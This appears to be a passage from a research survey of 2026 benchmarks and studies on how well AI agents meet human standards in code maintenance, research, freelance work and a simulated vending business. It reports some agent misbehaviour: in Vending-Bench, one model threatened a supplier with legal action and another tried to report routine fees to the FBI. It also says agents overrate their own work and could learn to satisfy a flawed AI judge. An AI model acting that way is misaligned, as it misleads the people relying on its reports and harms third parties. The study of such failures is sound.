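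Two benchmarks have since scored 2026 models on more than whether the code works. SWE-Gate tests repairs and reviewers' requirements separately, and He and colleagues ran it on four models, from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to GPT-5.5.

| Model | Repair works | Repair works and meets the requirement | Gap | Working repairs that break the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 4% | 5 points | 54% |
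| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 40% | 22 points | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 43% | 24 points | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 53% | 22 points | 30% |

The stronger models have a much larger gap in points than GPT-4o-mini (fourth column), but they break the requirement less often when their repair works (last column). The problem therefore appears to be getting worse by the first measure and better by the second. The second measure is the useful one for a maintainer reviewing working patches.

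The improvement is modest and not very certain. GPT-4o-mini produced only 28 working repairs, so its 54% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and those 28 were presumably among the easier tasks. The other three models are close together. The models also differ in size and developer, so the table compares weak models with strong ones rather than tracking one model family over time.

Some requirements remain much harder than others. Of the three stronger models' working repairs, 74 to 82% kept a missing value distinct from an empty one where the review had asked for it. The models did worse when a fix had to cover related cases beyond the one in the bug report (46 to 63%) or properly release resources such as open files (54 to 63%). He and colleagues suggest that a patch confined to the immediate failure tends to miss both of these requirements.

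FrontierCode uses broader criteria, written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including those for style and readability. When Lu and colleagues launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

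Cognition's announcement stresses the 13.4%. But the three sets are nested, so the same figures imply that the model scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. These two scores are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting. An agent can be close to a maintainer's standard on one group of tasks and far below it on another. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it benefits from low scores for existing models.

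Scores have risen since. On the hardest 100 tasks, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 53.4 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Those scores are for version 1.1, so the 20-point rise from Claude Opus 4.8 reflects both better models and changes to the benchmark. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

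The newest models score close together on version 1.1. In the product post *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026), Cognition reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came within 0.4 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the full set and beat Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore scored lower than its predecessor, Fable 5.

These results suggest that agents now meet maintainers' written standards more often than in mid-2026. They don't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the published scores combine working code and good code in one number. If the share of submissions that merely work also rose by 20 points, the gap would be unchanged. All the scores come from Cognition's own data, which Epoch AI republishes with the label "Not enough info".

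### Telling the agent what reviewers want

To see how much a better prompt could help, He and colleagues ran every SWE-Gate task twice, once with the reviewer's requirement in the prompt and once without it. The tests were the same both times.

| Model | Repair works: not told / told | Works and meets the requirement: not told / told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 74.9% | 41.3% / 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% / 66.7% | 38.0% / 42.9% |
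| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% / 61.7% | 36.3% / 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 9.2% | 3.3% / 4.3% |

Stating the requirement cut GPT-5.5's gap between working repairs and fully acceptable ones by about a third, from 34 to 22 points. GPT-5.4-mini's gap shrank by 13 points, but ten of those came from a drop in working repairs and only three from a rise in acceptable ones. He et al. think the extra requirement may make a repair more complex and steer the agent away from a simple fix that would have worked. They ran each model once per task in each condition, so the small gains of the three weaker models might be due to chance.

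A stronger model seems to make better use of the same instruction, so prompting may help more in future. But this experiment tests prompting under favorable conditions, because a real maintainer doesn't know in advance which convention a patch will break. FrontierCode's prompts are more realistic because they include the project's general rules for tests, formatting and style. Even with those rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks.

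### AI judges and rubrics as rewards

If an AI model could judge code as a maintainer does, it could supply all three kinds of success signal. An agent could use it to check a patch before submitting, an evaluator could use it to score thousands of patches, and a developer could use its judgments as rewards when training another model. How much this would help depends on the mistakes the judge makes.

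*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) studies the conflicts that arise when two people change the same lines of code and someone has to combine the changes. The researchers used an AI judge to decide whether a proposed combination matched what the developer had really done, and compared its verdicts with people's on 292 cases. People had accepted every combination the judge accepted, but the judge accepted only 64.6% of the combinations that people considered good, so success rates based on its verdicts are minimums.

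The same judge also accepted four of the five combinations that failed a simple automatic check of the code's structure. Five cases is a small sample, but a model that reads code for its meaning can evidently miss a fault that an ordinary program finds immediately. The researchers conclude that programs should check structure and leave the rest to the judge. Their judge also had the advantage of seeing the developer's own answer, which an agent working on a new problem doesn't have.

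Judges also disagree with one another. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tests how well AI models review code, using comments that human reviewers left on real pull requests, and has an AI judge score the reviews. Agreement, measured by κ (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 when the judge was validated against an explicit rubric and 0.616 when a second judge model was added. That is good enough to compare groups of reviews, but whether a particular submission passes could depend on the choice of judge.

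*MathlibPR* (2026) provides a more direct test by asking AI models whether a proposed change to a library of formal mathematics is ready to merge. A program can check the proofs, so the models have to assess the other qualities that maintainers want. Each model gives a verdict and a probability, and lists what is blocking the merge. One measure is whether the model correctly ranks different versions of the same proposed change. A model that did this reliably could help an agent decide whether its latest revision was an improvement.

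FrontierCode illustrates how much work a dependable rubric can take. Programs check whatever they can, and an AI model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad code, then wrote a good but unusual solution to see whether the rubric would reject it. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out properly. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition claims an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-bench Pro, but its post describes this as fewer false positives in one place and as fewer false positives and false negatives in another.

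None of these four projects trained a model on a judge's verdicts, so they provide no evidence about whether rubric rewards would make maintainers accept more code. Such rewards would at least cover readability and scope, which ordinary tests don't measure. The risk, as with tests, is that a model would learn to satisfy the judge even where the judge is wrong. Scores on benchmarks such as FrontierCode could then rise faster than real acceptance, and only new human reviews would reveal it.

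### A round of feedback

METR's agents had no chance to revise their patches, and maintainers accepted only 40% of those that passed. If agents had revised the other 60%, and maintainers had accepted 40% of the revisions, the total would have reached roughly 64%, close to the 68% of human-written patches they accepted. Agents might do better than this because they would have the maintainers' comments to work from, or worse because the rejected patches are probably the harder ones.

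Evidence from real projects is indirect. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged most pull requests written with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but that nearly half of the merged ones needed human revision first. Many of the faults were therefore fixable, though this doesn't show that the agent could have fixed them alone. It would also need to know what to fix, and a second study cited in the paper, which examined 717 closed pull requests by agents, found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

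## Does the gap appear in real work that people judge?

Maintainers' reviews cover code that an agent wrote alone, but many people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves, and much of their work isn't code. Other studies have therefore timed experienced developers with and without AI, or asked experts to judge agents' research papers, freelance projects and office documents. Agents did badly on open-ended research and most freelance projects, but came close to professionals on self-contained office tasks. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of messiness.

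### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real issues, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. One project was stdlib-js, which also supplied most of the issues in METR's small study of agent-written code.

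Researchers randomly chose the issues on which developers could use AI. On those issues, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long they worked on each issue, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The measured time savings would therefore be small if AI produced code quickly but the developer then spent hours making it acceptable.

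Issues took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers never had to use AI, so the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when it would help. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

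Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had too little data to test the causes separately.

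Missing context, the projects' high standards and the length of the tasks could each explain the result. In METR's own repository, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same were true here, a two-hour issue would take an outsider at least ten hours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about one hour. An agent would then be unreliable on these issues even if they weren't messy. Nobody rated the issues for messiness. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

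### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
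| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest that AI had become more helpful, but both later intervals include zero effect. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where Becker and colleagues would have expected AI to help more. The new developers saved less time than the original developers, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

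METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

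In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all ten is about 18%.

Time is also hard to measure when agents work in the background. A developer might give an agent a task and do something unrelated while it runs, and it isn't clear how much of that time to count. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times doesn't capture.

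METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a discussion forum, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data overall, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI.

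The second trial therefore gives little reason to think that agents still slow experienced developers down. It also doesn't show that agents can work alone, because a developer who corrects an agent's mistakes can save time even if the agent rarely finishes a task without help.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers used coding agents in the first seven months of 2026. Success rates generally rose over that period, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

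That puts an upper limit on how much the agents did alone. If they succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they did so without any intervention on fewer than 40%. The figure doesn't prove that the agents would have failed without the interventions, because a researcher might step in to save time or because they changed their mind about what they want. OpenAI doesn't separate these cases from corrections of mistakes, but concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

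Length is therefore one possible explanation. Another is missing context, since a researcher may only realise what the agent needs to know after seeing its first attempt. The standard of judgement is harder to assess because an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably removed many of the messiest tasks, whose results are the hardest to confirm. The intervention rate on those tasks could be higher.

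OpenAI describes its system as an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of the agents' text.

### Two research papers, both rejected

An agent doing a whole research project must make those choices itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors could judge the results in detail.

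The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers. It had to go off when the model became less accurate on new data, but not in response to harmless changes such as a different scale.

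The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't help with the research. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

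They still rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. In the personality paper, the agent had tested a few hand-picked traits on small datasets without explaining its choices. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand."

The other agent tried six ways of building the alarm and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that none would work. In the paper, the agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

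A missing success signal can't fully explain these failures, because both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment.

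The AI reviewer provided a poor signal, though. It usually gave a "weak reject", which made the papers look closer to acceptable than they were, and it listed serious faults alongside minor ones. An outside reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The projects' length alone would also predict failure. If a project takes people three months, or about 500 hours, METR's formula (with the β of 0.86 used earlier) gives an agent with a 16-hour horizon roughly a 5% chance of success. This stretches the formula far beyond its data, and the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. But even without an extra penalty for messiness, the time horizon would lead us to expect both attempts to fail.

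The agents' failures suggest that length wasn't the only problem. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not to how few there were. More time might have produced longer papers with the same faults. The researchers disagree about whether to call the underlying weakness a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion.

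The standard was high, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The paper acknowledges that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. One of them also helped write the original alarm paper. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. In experiments at NeurIPS, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. But these papers were far from the borderline, and the conference would have rejected both without review for exceeding the nine-page limit.

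Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset instead of relying on artificial changes, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no novel contribution. The weaknesses therefore don't seem specific to one model or scaffold. But two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

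An agent with a similar setup, using the older Claude Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app on its own. An app also has to satisfy people, but a developer can see whether it runs and knows roughly what a finished one looks like.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger sample of work that people judge. It contains 240 freelance projects, mostly from professionals on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

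Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were too basic to be explained by strict evaluators. About 18% of submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes, and in some sets of pictures the same house looked different from one view to the next.

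Agents matched or beat the professionals on a few projects, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

By mid-2026, scores had risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5 when evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but a score of 15.8% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about 5 points.

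Some of the rise may come from better scaffolds. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. They also had a critic, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that the critic improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

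An AI critic can help an agent improve without being a reliable final judge. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human evaluators' overall verdict on four earlier models. It then tested the judge on two newer ones:

| Models | Human evaluators accept | Automated judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
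| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The adjustment guaranteed the close match for the earlier models, so only the last two rows test the judge. The judge ranked models in nearly the right order but made the new ones look two to three times as successful as they were. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. Asked to design a bathroom, the agent used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match its crude 3D model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which is still difficult for AI agents.

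Project length doesn't explain the low scores, because agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but impossible for an agent, while an agent can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't suit this kind of work, so METR's method of subtracting the effect of length wouldn't work here either.

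Missing context is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers checked that the brief and files contained everything necessary. The projects would still score several points on METR's messiness list, since they are real work with unstated standards and no ready-made way to check the result. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when it involves images, sound or interaction. It is hard to tell here whether agents fail because they lack a success signal or because they are weak at visual work, since an agent that can't see a fault in a 3D model won't know the model needs fixing.

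The benchmark leaves out projects that require conversations with the client, teamwork or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. An agent could therefore succeed on every project in the benchmark and still be worse than people at other freelance work.

### Office work that experts compare

Agents have done much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to create tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. The 2025 paper already found that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work.

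Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores are from February 2026:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is necessary | Only what is necessary | Much that is irrelevant |
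| Who judges | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score, with experts preferring its work on 60% of tasks and calling it a tie on 14%. So work judged by people doesn't always score low. OpenAI both runs the benchmark and makes the model, but the experts' comparisons do test whether professionals find the work good.

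Expert comparisons differ from a maintainer's decision to merge because an expert can choose the better of two documents without having to use either one. An expert could prefer an AI's report because it is clearer and miss a wrong figure that would have caused trouble later. Brand and Burnham say that little is known about how far the experts think like paying customers rather than reacting to surface qualities. But a document that loses the comparison may still be usable.

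Agents did worse on the two-hour APEX-Agents tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones, so length doesn't explain the lower scores. Messiness could be the reason. In an APEX-Agents task, an agent might have to value a company using documents stored among duplicates, half-finished work and files about unrelated companies. But the tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI models, and the agents had no web access and an awkward set of 79 tools. Any of these could have lowered the scores.

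GDPval tasks are less messy than most office work. Each comes with clear instructions and doesn't require asking a colleague what the client wants or remembering what the company decided last month. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI takes over whole jobs.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, more reasoning effort or a better scaffold. This is more direct evidence about missing context than a comparison between benchmarks. Running the same APEX-Agents tasks with and without the irrelevant files would show how much those files lower success.

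## How do agents fare in work that continues without an endpoint?

A freelance project or an office document is finished once someone accepts or rejects it. In continuing work, an agent starts each day from the results of its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones. Researchers have studied this mainly with software that changes over months and with small retail businesses, most of them simulated. Agents often build on their own mistakes and break software that used to work. Researchers still score the agents in all of these settings, so the studies test how agents handle continuing work more than how they handle the absence of a success signal.

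### Keeping software working for months

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight developers on 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, the model starts from one version of a project and works toward a later version, which the project's own developers reached after an average of 233 days and 71 changes.

Each task runs for at most 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent sees which of the later version's tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements in plain language. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them, and a program runs the tests. The next round starts from whatever code the programmer left.

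After each round, the code gets a score a that depends on how many tests it passes:

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

Here n is the number of tests that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start, and n* the number that pass in the target version. If 50 tests passed at the start and 100 pass in the target, code that passes 75 scores 0.5 and code that passes 40 scores −0.2. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds, with weight γ^i for round i. When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. If one agent scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, both average 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the declining agent gets 0.51 and the improving one 0.69.

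Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same developer, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. Most models still finished fewer than half of the tasks. Their main weakness was regressions, in which a change makes a previously passing test fail. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

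A small risk in each round can produce such figures. If the rounds were independent, an agent with a 7% chance of causing a regression in each would complete 20 rounds without a regression about a quarter of the time. Halving the risk would raise that to about half the time. Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break something.

The set-up probably makes regressions more common than they would be in practice, because the instructions forbid both agents from running the tests. The programmer can't find out that it has broken something until its round is over, whereas a developer would normally run the tests before submitting a change. The set-up also makes the task easier in one way, because the architect gets a full list of failing tests every round, including any the programmer has just broken, whereas few real maintainers know exactly what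 their software will have to do eight months later.

SWE-CI also doesn't clearly show whether an agent's own code makes its later work harder. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. Even that increase may have occurred because agents meet the easy requirements first and have only hard ones left. All 20 models wrote code that scored worse than the human version on a standard index of maintainability, but the index only estimates how hard the code will be to change. A direct test is to have an agent do the same task on agent-written and human-written code.

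### The same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this test with issues from four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each issue, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the result only if it passed the project's existing tests and didn't already resolve the issue. The same model then tried to resolve the issue twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent-written version.

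The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate was lower on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the other differences mean little. For example, one benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there amounts to two tasks.

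The pooled results are more convincing. In 454 cases, a model resolved the issue on only one of the two versions of the code, and 64.3% of those successes were on the developers' version. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, so many of these cases must be due to chance. But chance alone should favour each version about equally often, and would almost never produce a split this uneven.

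Standard measures of complexity and length didn't predict which version would lead to success. Changes the agent had made to how the code handles bad input or errors were a better predictor. For example, an agent might quietly substitute an empty value where the developers' code would have raised an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But the full statistical model explained little of the variation, and when an AI judge examined failures on agent-written code with such a change, it could trace only about a fifth of them to the change.

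Models may also do better on the developers' code if they have memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified, because those fixes are more likely to work on the code they were written for.

### Unfinished work that the next agent inherits

Patel and colleagues discarded any agent-written code that failed the existing tests, but in an ongoing role, the next task starts from the agent's code whether it works or not. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on later maintenance in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

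The researchers built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Hidden tests check the new task and all the earlier ones. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, apart from a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if a test that kept passing in the replay later fails in an agent's run, the agent's changes caused the failure.

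Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted 1,996 later tasks from both starting points. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own changes, and all ten combinations of system and model showed a drop. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

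The gap grew to 14 points when success also required all the earlier tests to pass:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Inherited test failures account for essentially the whole gap. This is partly by definition, because an inherited failure counts against the agent even if it does the new task perfectly. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when the starting code already failed earlier tests.

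An example from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, shows how one failure leads to another. The first task was to add a function that reads such a list from a string of text. The agent's version split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept text in another part of the library. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its faulty method and failed again.

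The drop in success also grows, at least over these short sequences. Agents starting from their own changes solved the second task 4.0 percentage points less often and the third 7.2 points less often. No system completed all three tasks, with every test still passing, in more than 24% of sequences.

Most of these inherited failures are probably unfinished work rather than damage to working code. Agents solved the first task about 43% of the time, averaged over the ten combinations, so more than half of the second tasks began with an inherited failure. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent hadn't produced a valid change.

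The agents also had no way of knowing about these failures. They never saw the hidden tests, nobody asked them to repair earlier work, and each task began in a new session with no memory of the last one. In this respect the experiment is more like a role without a success signal than SWE-CI is. The 1.9% figure therefore shows how rarely agents find and fix such faults unprompted. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks after each change, but their experiment doesn't measure how much this would help.

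Vague instructions may also have caused some failures. Half were 24 words or shorter, and the researchers reconstructed 137 of the 300 from brief descriptions of the original changes. The main results were similar for those 137 tasks and for the rest.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' once it passes the earlier tests. Patel and colleagues found a drop in success even though all of their agent-written code had passed its tests, but the two results differ less than this suggests. Where the earlier tests passed, Pan and colleagues' agents solved the new task alone 1.4 points less often from their own code than from the developers', with a 95% interval from 4.0 points less to 1.1 points more. Patel and colleagues' average drop for bug fixes was 4.05 points, at the edge of that range. Patel and colleagues' agents also had to change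 functions that an agent had just rewritten, whereas 55 of Pan and colleagues' 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones.

Code that passes its tests can also have a problem that appears only in later tasks. In a project that handles schedules, the first task was to make the software work with Python 3. The developers defined replacements for some outdated terms once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that the developers added later relied on their file-wide definitions, so the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task. This example is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code to fit their own solution.

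### A simulated vending machine

Running a business depends on earlier decisions in a different way, because money spent on the wrong stock can't be spent on anything else. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, keep the machine stocked and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is difficult.

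An AI model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products. Every morning the agent learns what it sold and whether it has new email. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

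Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours. These are some of the results:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

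On average, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned far more than the person, but its results varied widely. In its best run, it tracked each product's sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its worst, it sold nothing. Every model had runs that derailed, and four of the nine finished with less than their starting $500 on average. There was only one human run, so it can't show how much people's results would vary, though the participant thought going bankrupt would be very unlikely.

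Net worth overstates even the best result. In its most successful run by that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with no more than its original $500 in cash. Most of its gain was in unsold inventory, because it kept ordering new products instead of using what it already had in storage. The score counts that inventory at full wholesale price, whether or not anyone would have bought it.

### One misread email

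Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. It told a helper agent to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods weren't there yet. The agents often concluded that something was seriously wrong, whereas a person would probably have checked again later in the day.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the $2 fee continued, it mistook the charges for theft and tried to report them to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and then threatened the supplier with legal action. It set shorter and shorter deadlines until it demanded a refund within one second. o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

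The agents received an error message and could have found out what had happened by checking the inventory or the inbox, so a missing success signal doesn't explain these failures. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered after hundreds of wasted messages, when it noticed the date on a delivery email.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of work. The study examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions with a definite answer. The mistake that led to failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that agents often fail to use evidence they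 already have.

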